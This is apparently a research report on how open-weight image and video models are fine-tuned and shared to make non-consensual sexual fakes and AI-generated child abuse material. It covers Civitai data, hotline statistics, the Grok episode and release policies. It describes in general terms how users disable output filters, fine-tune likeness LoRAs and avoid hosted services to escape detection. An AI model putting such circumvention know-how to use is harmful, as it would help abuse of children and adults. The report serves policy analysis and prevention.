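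The total of 23,947 leaves out models with discreet descriptions but includes duplicates, because Wang and colleagues counted copies on different sites separately. Copies that one site had taken from another made up 41% of the models.

Most of these models were built on other fine-tunes rather than directly on an official release. Of the 22,135 that disclosed a base model, 57% were built on two families that were further trained from Stable Diffusion XL. Another 22% used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. Better safety training in a new release would not affect any of these models.

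### Paid requests

Civitai also let users offer payment for models and images through "bounties". *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 public requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA, which the requester and others could reuse, and 30% asked for images.

Ghosh and colleagues classified 48% of the requests as NSFW, and the weekly share had passed half by September 2024. A request counted if at least one of its example pictures was rated for partial nudity, adult themes or anything stronger, or if its text asked for adult content. A less strict classifier from OpenAI flagged sexual content in 1,092 of the 4,704 requests with pictures, or 23%.

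Requests for real people were less common, at 323 (7%), and 289 of these were for women. Only 24 were openly NSFW. In four cases, the requester claimed to want pictures of themselves or their spouse, which other users could not verify. Civitai's notice that only non-sexual pictures of real people were allowed appeared on 86% of the requests without NSFW content but on only 14 of the 24 (58%) with it.

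Requesters paid an average of only $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for others, about $27,000 in total. Ghosh and colleagues treat this total as a minimum because some requesters discussed paying additional contributors outside the official system. The most active fifth of users posted 56% of the requests for real people and 49% of the NSFW requests.

Some creators also sell custom models directly. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models on three sites to a single commission service, mainly through two shared documents. One was an order form with prices for 649 characters and art styles, and the other showed 914 completed orders. The models were mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, so the service is better evidence of demand for explicit content than for likenesses of real people.

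### Official versions and popular fine-tunes compared

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) found that official models and popular community fine-tunes differed less than they should if fine-tuning had removed effective safeguards. In that case, the official models should refuse or fail at requests that the fine-tunes fulfil. In June 2024, they selected the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, all official versions, and the five most downloaded on Civitai, all community fine-tunes. They generated 24,000 images from 50 prompts for nudity, sexual acts, violence and compromising scenes with public figures. A commercial moderation service then checked the images.

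The official versions were safer as a group than the community fine-tunes. Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest, with 55% of its images counted as safe, compared with 18% for the worst community fine-tune. The average for all ten models was 35.5%. None of them showed any sign of refusing requests, so even the best official version produced a lot of unsafe content.

The study didn't compare each fine-tune with its base model, so it can't show how much fine-tuning contributed. Stable Diffusion 3 was also the newest of the ten, so its better result may be due to its training data or design. Most of the pictures of public figures were unrecognisable or too unrealistic to be useful for abuse. A base model that readily generates nudity may still be unable to generate a convincing likeness of a particular person, which helps explain the demand for likeness models.

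Wang and colleagues compared 170 models from their collection with 18 of the base models behind them on 34 harmful prompts. A vision-language model scored the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5.

| Models and prompts | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Base models, all prompts | 3.07 |
| Fine-tunes, all prompts | 3.12 |
| Fine-tunes, prompts for their advertised purpose | 3.42 |
| The same, with the creator's trigger words | 3.49 |

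Across all 34 prompts, the fine-tunes were barely more harmful than the base models. They were more harmful mainly on prompts that matched their speciality. Part of that difference could come from the choice of prompts, because the base models' score covers all 34 rather than only the matching ones. Either way, the base models already had most of the harmful ability. The fine-tunes mostly added content to models that had few restrictions, and seldom had to remove a safeguard.

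Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with just the word "woman" or "man", using the same starting noise each time. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This contrast was stronger than in the official Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. The result suggests that popular fine-tunes can produce nudity that users didn't request, though the test is too small to estimate how often this happens.

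### How soon unprotected versions appeared

Users could easily turn off the first Stable Diffusion's main safeguard, an output filter, from the model's release in August 2022, as Kamachee and colleagues note. This required no fine-tuning.

Few creators of openly harmful models include such a filter. Wang and colleagues found the standard one in only 45 of the 1,141 full models in their collection, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it. The filter is an optional component, so its absence doesn't prove that a creator removed it on purpose.

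Fine-tunes with explicit content followed within about two months. The earliest in Wang and colleagues' collection, a model for fetish images, dates from October 2022. The first celebrity model on Civitai appeared in November 2022, but the site had only just opened, so earlier ones may have circulated elsewhere. FLUX.1 was released in August 2024, and the number of new celebrity models rose later that month. Hawkins and colleagues don't report how many of that month's uploads were based on FLUX.1.

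These dates are accurate only to the month, and the true delays may be shorter, because a collection made years later misses models that creators or sites have deleted. The dates are also for fine-tunes that add content and likenesses. None of these studies dates the first fine-tune that undid safety training in the weights of a major release, so it is unknown how quickly users undo such training outside the laboratory. For the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, the only evidence is anecdotal and comes from the community plan to raise money for unrestricted models.

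### What metadata cannot show

People make more models than they publish. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024. Wagner and Cetinic found only 221,304 public adapters there in January 2025, including those from earlier years and those trained elsewhere. At least half of the LoRAs trained on Civitai in 2024 were therefore not public there. Many were probably failed attempts, but outsiders can't tell what the rest were for.

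Other models circulate outside the main sites. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from an anonymous forum between June and November 2025 and found 156 LoRA files that targeted 141 female celebrities. Members of such communities also share files through temporary file-sharing services and private messages, which studies of model-sharing sites don't cover. Counts based on one site also miss copies posted elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced models from Civitai to copies on Hugging Face.

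Names and tags can also exaggerate the problem. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that they associate with models for NCII or CSAM, and found more than 29,000 models. But the words include "realistic" and "girl", which fit many harmless models, and the researchers say that such a word in a name is not a clear sign of an abusive purpose.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. One person may download a model several times and never run it, while another may make thousands of pictures from a single copy. Some people don't download models at all because commercial services run them for customers. Wang and colleagues searched two such services and found 3,930 matches for models in their collection, but neither service discloses how often people use those models.

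None of these studies can link a download to an abusive image. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could judge the models only by their descriptions and examples. The studies of Civitai's images cover only what users chose to post there. If someone made a sexual image of a colleague at home and sent it to others, these records would show at most one more download.

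## Records of harm to adults and children

Records from hotlines, police and victims show that people fine-tune open-weight models to make CSAM of real children, and that schoolchildren now make sexual fakes of their classmates. But these records start with an abusive image or the person it depicts, and they seldom identify the model that made the image. They therefore can't show how much of the harm depends on open weights, let alone on safety training that failed.

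### Images found by the Internet Watch Foundation

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British hotline with legal permission to view and assess abuse images. Its analysts follow up reports from the public and search for material themselves. Their main count of AI-generated CSAM covers only images realistic enough to pass for photographs, and they record cartoons and other drawn images separately.

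Between January and June 2026, analysts found 6,310 abuse images made with AI, which exceeds the total for the whole of 2025 by about 40%, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Most showed girls, and the children were generally between 7 and 13 years old. Some were under two, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

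The longer trend is less regular than this rise suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, of which 8,029 date from 2025, leaving about 7,000 for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 |
| Images | about 7,000 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |

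The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands. The rise in images in 2026 therefore starts from a low year, but analysts still found 1.8 times as many images per month in early 2026 as in 2024.

The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges that these totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. It also suggests that new open video models contributed to the jump in 2025, and that some people may have switched from making still images to videos. That would fit the table, but the foundation doesn't record such changes and relies on its analysts' impressions. The totals also count files, not children, and one person may generate many images of the same child.

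The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025. The true share is probably higher. The foundation's chief executive writes in *Harm without limits* (2026) that experts can often tell an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know the depicted event never happened. Analysts may therefore mistake a convincing fake of an unfamiliar child for a photograph. They also can't see what people keep on their own computers or exchange in encrypted messages.

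### Reports to the US National Center

The largest numbers come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that runs a reporting service called the CyberTipline. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation that they become aware of. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the total for 2025:

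| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division: no usable information about victims or offenders | 1.1 million |
| Material that companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
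| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | over 133,000 |

Most of the jump in 2025 came from Amazon scanning data for training its AI models. Amazon compared the files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, much as Thiel had done with LAION-5B. It said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and about 99.97% came from scanning training data that wasn't its own, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. NCMEC's form had only one "Generative AI" checkbox, so a company that found an old photograph in its training data ticked the same box as one whose users had generated a new image.

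A company can therefore add hundreds of thousands of "AI reports" by checking a new collection of web images, even if nobody has generated any images with AI. In the first half of 2025, Amazon made 380,000 such reports, and Techdirt calculates that nearly 80% of all reports in the category involved no AI-generated CSAM. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, says early press coverage did not make clear what Amazon's figure meant.

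Bloomberg published the explanation in January 2026, but the misunderstanding has persisted. In July, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a WebWire press release about MIT research, described the 1.5 million as reports of AI-generated CSAM. Tangermann's *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (2026) made the same mistake in October.

Amazon's finds show how much abuse material circulates in data collected for AI. But the company didn't disclose where it had found the files, and the head of the CyberTipline called the reports "inactionable", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

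A better measure is the 182,000 reports that NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes as involving "offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of the table's three categories for users. However, about 80% of these reports are the 145,000 without a prompt, a category that doesn't show how often the user obtained a new image. About 7,000 reports clearly concern generated material.

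These figures are also a poor guide to open-weight models. A company can report an attempt to generate CSAM only if it can see what its users are doing. Someone who runs a model at home does not appear in the CyberTipline data unless they later upload the result to a service that checks for CSAM. The categories for attempted generation therefore mostly reflect hosted services, and a rise in them is little evidence that misuse of open models has risen or fallen.

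NCMEC staff provide firmer evidence that generated images circulate. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. Over 2024 and 2025, NCMEC counted more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. This count is a minimum, because most reports never lead to an identified child. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

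### Open models in abuse communities

Direct observation of offenders is more informative about open models than the totals are. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders generating AI CSAM", because they run on a person's own computer without moderation. Its analysts saw offenders advise one another against hosted services such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, for fear that the operator would keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

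The analysts have also found the fine-tunes themselves. In December 2025, one forum on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to visit, offered 202 models. Some produced likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors or young athletes, and others specialised in sexual content. Researchers found the same division between likenesses and explicit content on Civitai. The foundation thinks there are many more such models, because members also exchange them in closed groups.

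Europol, the European Union's police agency, reached a similar conclusion based on what offenders discuss and share. In a technical note for EU governments, Europol (2026) names Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX as the most popular starting points for fine-tuning. It concludes that the fine-tuned versions, not the base models in ordinary use, are suitable for generating CSAM. The note doesn't compare images from the two kinds of model, and researchers can't easily do so either, because generating the images would be a crime.

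Europol also writes that offenders can use fine-tuning to weaken or bypass a base model's safeguards. Laboratory experiments make this plausible, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 relied mainly on an optional output filter for safety. Fine-tuning that model mainly adds what it lacked, such as the ability to depict a particular child's face.

The number of open models used for CSAM seems to have grown quickly. Tangermann, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety researcher at Thorn, knows of more than 500, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Better detection could account for part of this growth, and the count doesn't show how many images each model produced.

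### Sexual fakes in schools

Most of what hotlines record is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but the same tools also produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults and teenagers. An image of someone under 18 can be both. Many of the known cases began with a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

The Internet Watch Foundation describes three cases that became widely known:

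- **Spain, 2023:** twenty girls between 11 and 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps. Investigators linked eleven boys to making the images or passing them on.
- **Romania:** a high-school student made fake nudes of eleven classmates, all of whom had some connection with him.
- **South Korea, 2024:** networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of sexual fakes involving more than 200 schools, as well as universities and the military. Of the victims, 92% were teenagers or in their twenties, and more than 80% of the people whom police arrested were teenagers.

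These cases show that people without technical training can produce such images, and that the victims often know the perpetrator. They are not evidence of how common the problem is, because they became known for being extreme.

Report Remove, a British service run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The monthly rate more than doubled. The count includes images altered with ordinary editing software, and some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the service. According to a summary of the same data by ESCB, a local child-safeguarding board in England, the service had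 acted on 268 reports of confirmed CSAM involving suspected fakes by the end of June.

Surveys of worry give much larger numbers, but they don't measure prevalence, because people who worry may never have been victims. In a 2024 survey by Girlguiding, a British youth organisation, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 were concerned that someone might use AI to make fake images of them or impersonate them. The UK Safer Internet Centre reported in 2026 that 60% of young people worried about inappropriate AI images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation cites both results.

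Nudify services have also become more capable. Earlier apps only altered still photographs, but in 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation saw apps that could turn any publicly available picture of someone into a sexual video. NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States in which classmates used such apps.

The models these services run are harder to identify. A nudify service could use open components, such as the popular undressing adapter on Civitai, but it could equally run its own model or forward requests to another company's system. Its users see only an app. A school case is therefore evidence of harm from AI images, but not by itself of harm from open weights.

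Fine-tunes can reach people who never download a model. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that in 2025 analysts identified subscription websites where customers chose from several "models of children" and generated their own images. Some of the models were clearly based on the likenesses of known abuse victims. If these sites work as they appear to, one person with technical skill can serve many customers without that skill.

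### Sexualised images from Grok

The largest documented episode involved a hosted service. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children. SpaceDaily reports that a new editing feature had made this possible with requests as simple as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the results publicly on X.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that the chatbot made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that it made about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

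The nonprofit's method is simple. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had generated in that period, and classified them with the help of an AI system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count: 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Scaling this up gives

0.65 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

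With a sample of this size, chance could shift the 65% by less than one point. The estimate of 23,000 for children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it roughly 20% too high or too low. Classification errors are probably a bigger problem for both figures, which depend on an AI system to identify sexualised images and people who look like children.

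"Sexualised" is also a much broader category than CSAM or nudity. It includes people in bikinis, and a sample of finished pictures can't show which of the people had agreed. The 23,000 is an estimate of everything Grok produced that met this loose standard, while the Internet Watch Foundation's figure of 4,586 for 2025 counts only the images its analysts found that met a strict legal one. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that Grok produced five times as much CSAM.

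Even with these reservations, the episode shows that keeping the weights private is not enough to prevent mass abuse. The operator controlled the model, the filters and the accounts, and still let users produce about 190 such images per minute without downloading or fine-tuning anything.

The operator could also intervene for everyone at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app continued to undress people in photographs. Outsiders could count the images because they were posted publicly. They cannot sample what people generate on their own computers in a comparable way, so the best-documented harm will tend to come from hosted services even if open models cause more.

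### Effects on victims

Much of the research on victims is based on survivors of photographed abuse. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the Internet Watch Foundation cites, nearly 70% of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said they had been. Two thirds said the endless circulation of the images was a central source of their trauma.

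The survey predates modern image generators, but its findings apply to survivors whose images offenders now use as training data. One of them, whom the foundation calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Analysts have found free LoRAs trained on images of her. Removing old photographs from the internet no longer stops new images from appearing. Another survivor told The Guardian that altered images could falsely suggest that she had enjoyed the abuse.

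The evidence of harm to people whose only abusive images are fakes relies more on individual accounts. Families report bullying, emotional harm and blackmail to NCMEC. In some cases, a child refused to send a nude picture, and the offender then generated one and used it to demand real ones. A fake image works as a threat as long as the child believes others will think it is real.

The Internet Watch Foundation also argues that viewing AI-generated CSAM makes contact offences more likely. It cites a 2021 Finnish survey in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said viewing CSAM had made them think about seeking contact with children, and 37% said they had sought it. The survey can't separate the effect of viewing from an interest that people already had, and it wasn't about AI images. The foundation has a stronger case for rejecting the opposite claim, that synthetic material keeps offenders away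 from children, because it knows of no evidence for it.

Realistic fakes also take up investigators' time. Police need to know whether a new image shows a child in danger, and NCMEC says correctly labelling AI material is critical to deciding which reports to handle first. Companies applied 11,000 labels themselves, leaving most of the labelling to NCMEC.

### From open weights to harm

People almost certainly fine-tune open-weight models for abuse. Hotline analysts and police have found such models, and the MIT researchers described in the WebWire press release had enough confirmed examples to test a detection method.

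The evidence that these fine-tunes produced the images in circulation is good but mostly qualitative. Forum members discuss their methods and post the results, and Europol and the Internet Watch Foundation independently describe the same practice. The foundation also reports that some image files contain metadata identifying the model and LoRA used. Counting these files would be the most direct way to estimate how many images come from fine-tunes, although the count would be incomplete because offenders can remove the metadata. Neither the foundation's annual totals nor NCMEC's categories include such a count.

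There is good evidence that the images harmed survivors like Olivia and the victims NCMEC has identified, though NCMEC's count covers every kind of generator. The harm in the school cases is also clear, but the model used is unknown.

The weakest step is the comparison with a world without open weights. Many people who used Grok or a nudify app wanted a quick result and didn't care where the model ran. If open models disappeared, most of them could presumably keep using hosted services for as long as those services allowed it. Offenders who avoid hosted services for fear of discovery don't have that alternative. They value offline models because nobody else can see what they do with them, and few operators would knowingly let them train a LoRA of a particular child. Open weights therefore probably matter most for CSAM made by committed offenders, and less for casual fakes.

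None of these records shows abuse with a model whose safety training had originally worked, so they can't isolate the effect of safety training that fails under fine-tuning. Two of the three starting points that Europol lists are older Stable Diffusion models, so better safety training in new releases can at most slow the move to more realistic models. That could still help, because the Internet Watch Foundation expects offenders to benefit as open models catch up with commercial ones.

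### Do open models only replace photo editing?

People made sexual fakes before image generators existed, first by pasting faces onto other bodies with photo editors and later with face-swapping programs. In January 2026, the former child actor Mara Wilson wrote in The Guardian about the use of her picture in child abuse images. According to the headline, AI is now putting others through the same nightmare, which suggests that her own case came before AI. On this view, open models mostly give people who already made sexual fakes a new tool for making them.

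The British reports from children include fakes of every kind, so they offer a rough test of whether AI fakes are only replacing edited ones. Replacement alone would leave the total about the same, but the monthly rate of reports more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Greater awareness may explain part of the rise.

Replacement is clearer in video, where the Internet Watch Foundation reports that generated films had largely taken over from the face-swaps it used to see. Analysts found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, so the new technique also spread much further than the old one.

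A convincing edit once took skill and time for every picture, but the boys in Spain needed only an app, and a finished LoRA can produce any number of new images of one person. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), a study of the harms of such images, calls the arrival of open diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 "a significant step-change" compared with earlier tools such as face-swapping.

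The replacement view is most convincing for someone who wants a single fake of an acquaintance and would otherwise have made a cruder one. Even then, the victim may be worse off, because people are more likely to believe a realistic image. The view fails for offenders who generate large sets of images of one child, which was impractical with photo editing.

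## Staged, gated and withdrawn releases

A developer who doubts that safety training will survive fine-tuning can still decide who gets the weights and when. These decisions seem to influence which models people use for sexual content. But nobody has shown that staging a release or withdrawing a published model has reduced the total amount of abuse.

### The developer's options

A developer has several options between selling access to a hosted model and publishing the weights for everyone. It can give the weights to approved researchers first, or require people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading. It can also keep its strongest model on its own servers and publish a weaker one, as Black Forest Labs has done with FLUX. A licence can prohibit particular uses under any of these arrangements.

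Kamachee and colleagues describe releasing a model in stages. The developer first offers a hosted model and watches what people ask for. It then lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, which reveals what they want to add. Next it publishes some of the network's layers but keeps the rest, so that nobody can run the model without the developer. It releases the full weights last. The developer can fix the problems it finds along the way until even one complete copy gets out.

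### The first Stable Diffusion

Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in two stages. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the weights to researchers who obtained access, while more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Just over a thousand researchers received the model in the second week of August 2022, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

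Someone soon leaked Stable Diffusion on the anonymous forum 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" (Mind Matters, 2022). The public release followed on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

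The leak shows how hard it is to keep weights within a group of a thousand people. But it is weak evidence about the value of staging, because it put the model into circulation only about five days early. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the public version 1.4 was trained for just a few more steps than version 1.3, which researchers already had. The company added a licence and an adjustable output filter, but neither changed what the weights could produce.

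A restricted release stage can reduce later harm only if the developer uses the time to find and fix problems. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that Stability AI's beta testing had included deliberate attempts to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Kamachee and colleagues contrast Stable Diffusion's release with that of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which appeared in April 2022. OpenAI kept the weights private, filtered the training data, prompts and finished pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people. Models derived from Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images. The two releases differed in several ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of private weights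 from that of the filters. The Grok episode suggests that private weights are not enough without the other safeguards.

### The release and withdrawal of version 1.5

Stability AI had even less control over the next version. Several organisations had developed Stable Diffusion together, and in October 2022 one of them, Runway, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. In julien-c's *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a public thread opened by a Hugging Face employee, Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for donating computing power. A staged release therefore needs the cooperation of every partner that holds the weights and has the right to publish them.

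In December 2023, after finding suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion, Fortune reported. Runway removed the official page eight months later, at the end of August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still available. The company called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News.

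Version 1.5 was then the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai continued to offer the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would take version 1.5 down only if there was evidence of misuse. Other people uploaded copies, and the page for one, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes its main file as identical to Runway's original.

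Months after the removal, Hawkins and colleagues still found over 3 million downloads a month. *Image Generation*, an undated list also from after the removal, shows three copies of the removed model with a total of about 1.7 million downloads. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much newer model, has one-nineteenth as many on the same list.

Downloads seem to have fallen by about half, which would be a substantial effect for a model that people could easily get elsewhere. But the newer FLUX.1 came out in the same month as the removal and may have drawn users away. Some of the missing downloads may also have come from programs that automatically fetched the file from the old address.

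Comparing these downloads with those of an older model whose official page stayed up, such as Stable Diffusion XL, would help to separate these explanations. If that model's downloads also halved, the removal probably made little difference. Hugging Face's download logs up to August 2025 are public, so someone could run this test, although it would measure downloads, not abuse. Europol's 2026 note suggests that abusers still use version 1.5.

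### What licences can prevent

The licence helps explain why the copies survived. A participant in the thread about Runway's release quoted the licence, which gives every recipient an "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model and its derivatives. Runway could take down its own page, but it couldn't cancel that right for people who kept to the terms.

The developers also tried to rule out some uses. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists as misuse both impersonating people without their consent and sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it". The second restriction concerns the consent of viewers, not of the person in the picture.

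Such rules are hard to enforce against someone who runs a model at home. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* lists a warning or account suspension as penalties for a violation, but a person who has the weights doesn't need an account. Licences have more effect on businesses and hosting platforms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tune that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Hugging Face's staff cited a clause against political use in the licence of one of the model's components. A ban on NCII could give a platform similar grounds to remove a model, though the platform would still have to choose to act.

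### Sexual use of open video models

Kamachee and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of releases. They identified ten families of open-weight video models released in 2024 or later, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They counted search results for each family on Civitai, an archive of Civitai's models, and six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content. They used sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII because searching for NCII itself raises ethical and legal problems.

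For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the others. Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 40.08% of the results on the sexual forums and 15.79% on the rest:

40.08 / 15.79 = 2.54

A ratio above 1 means a model was more popular for sexual content than for other purposes. The table combines these ratios with what the developers said about safeguards in their technical reports or by email. A dash means no ratio is available.

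| Model | Reddit | Models on Civitai and archive | Videos on Civitai | Reported safeguards | Licence prohibits NCII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | Data filter | No |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | – | None | Yes |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | None | Yes |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.46 | – | – | None | Yes |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 0.30 | 0.71 | – | None | Yes |
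| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Data filter, testing | No |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | None | No |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None | No |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | – | Testing | Yes |
| SeedVR2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | – | None | No |

Sexual use was heavily concentrated in two models, Wan and Stable Video Diffusion, which together accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual forums, compared with 40% on the others. Wan also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but it made up 91% of the other videos there too, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its general popularity on the site.

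Wan is the only family with a ratio above 1 in all three counts. LTX-Video's ratio was 0.04 on Reddit but 2.33 among models on Civitai and the archive, so its rank depends heavily on the source. Some search terms, such as "cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words, which adds noise to the counts.

The counts can't show whether abuse concentrated on models with few safeguards, because nearly all ten had few. No developer reported a staged release, a safety test after fine-tuning or safety training against sexual content. Wan, the family most associated with sexual content, was one of only two whose developers reported filtering the training data. Its developer, Alibaba, described the filter in one sentence and didn't reply to the researchers' questions, so the filter may have been weak. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of reporting kept them from directly analysing how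 safeguards relate to harm.

They therefore rely more on the history of still images to argue that company choices shape abuse. Searches for three sexual terms on Civitai returned at least 179,345 images for Stable Diffusion 1 but only 128 for version 2, whose training data was filtered, though version 2 was also far less popular overall.

The video counts give no evidence that licence bans work. Stable Video Diffusion had the largest share of results on the sexual forums, although its licence prohibited NCII in two places. Four of the five families without such a ban had Reddit ratios below 0.1. This doesn't mean that bans are useless, because developers may add them where they expect abuse.

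Another comparison slightly favours keeping weights private. When the researchers added Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator, to the Reddit counts, its ratio was 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan in the same calculation. xAI had deliberately allowed sexual video, so a stricter operator might have had an even lower ratio. Even so, Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions.

### Does it matter that nobody can recall the weights?

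The usual objection to restricting a release is that it comes too late. A user in the 2022 thread argued that it was too late as soon as version 1.4 appeared, because people quickly learned to turn off its filter. The user predicted that stricter versions would only lead fewer people to upgrade.

Much of this came true. Many users avoided version 2.0, and Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* notes that application developers can remove later protections or return to older versions. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous community that makes sexual fakes, found that harmful fine-tunes are very hard to remove permanently, so it advises platforms to focus on preventing their publication.

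But the same study shows that people move to newer models. Of the LoRAs shared in the community, 35.9% were for Stable Diffusion XL and 29.5% for FLUX. Neither model existed when the first Stable Diffusion leaked, so about two thirds of these LoRAs depend on later decisions to publish weights. If the developers had kept these models private, community members would have had to use models that produce less realistic images or wait for another company to publish something as good.

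Relatively few developers make the release decisions that matter most. The 200 most downloaded AI models of all kinds on Hugging Face (2026) account for 49.6% of all downloads. One cautious developer may achieve little if a competitor releases an equally capable model the next month, but several could make a difference together.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that obstacles reduce abuse even when determined people can get around them, especially since many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The analogy is limited because someone who pirates films has to search for each one, whereas a model downloaded once can be used for years. The obstacles also have to affect the people who run nudify services, since their customers need no technical skill.

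The value of delay depends on what people would use in the meantime. Suppose a new model would lead to 1,000 abusive images a month. Holding it back for six months would prevent 6,000 images if nobody had a substitute, but only 600 if people made 90% of them with an older model instead. After the release, abuse would be as common as it would have been without the delay, unless the developer had improved the safeguards or the law and the platforms had adapted.

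### The benefits of open release

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Willison was excited about Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had "released the whole thing", so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home, even for commercial work.

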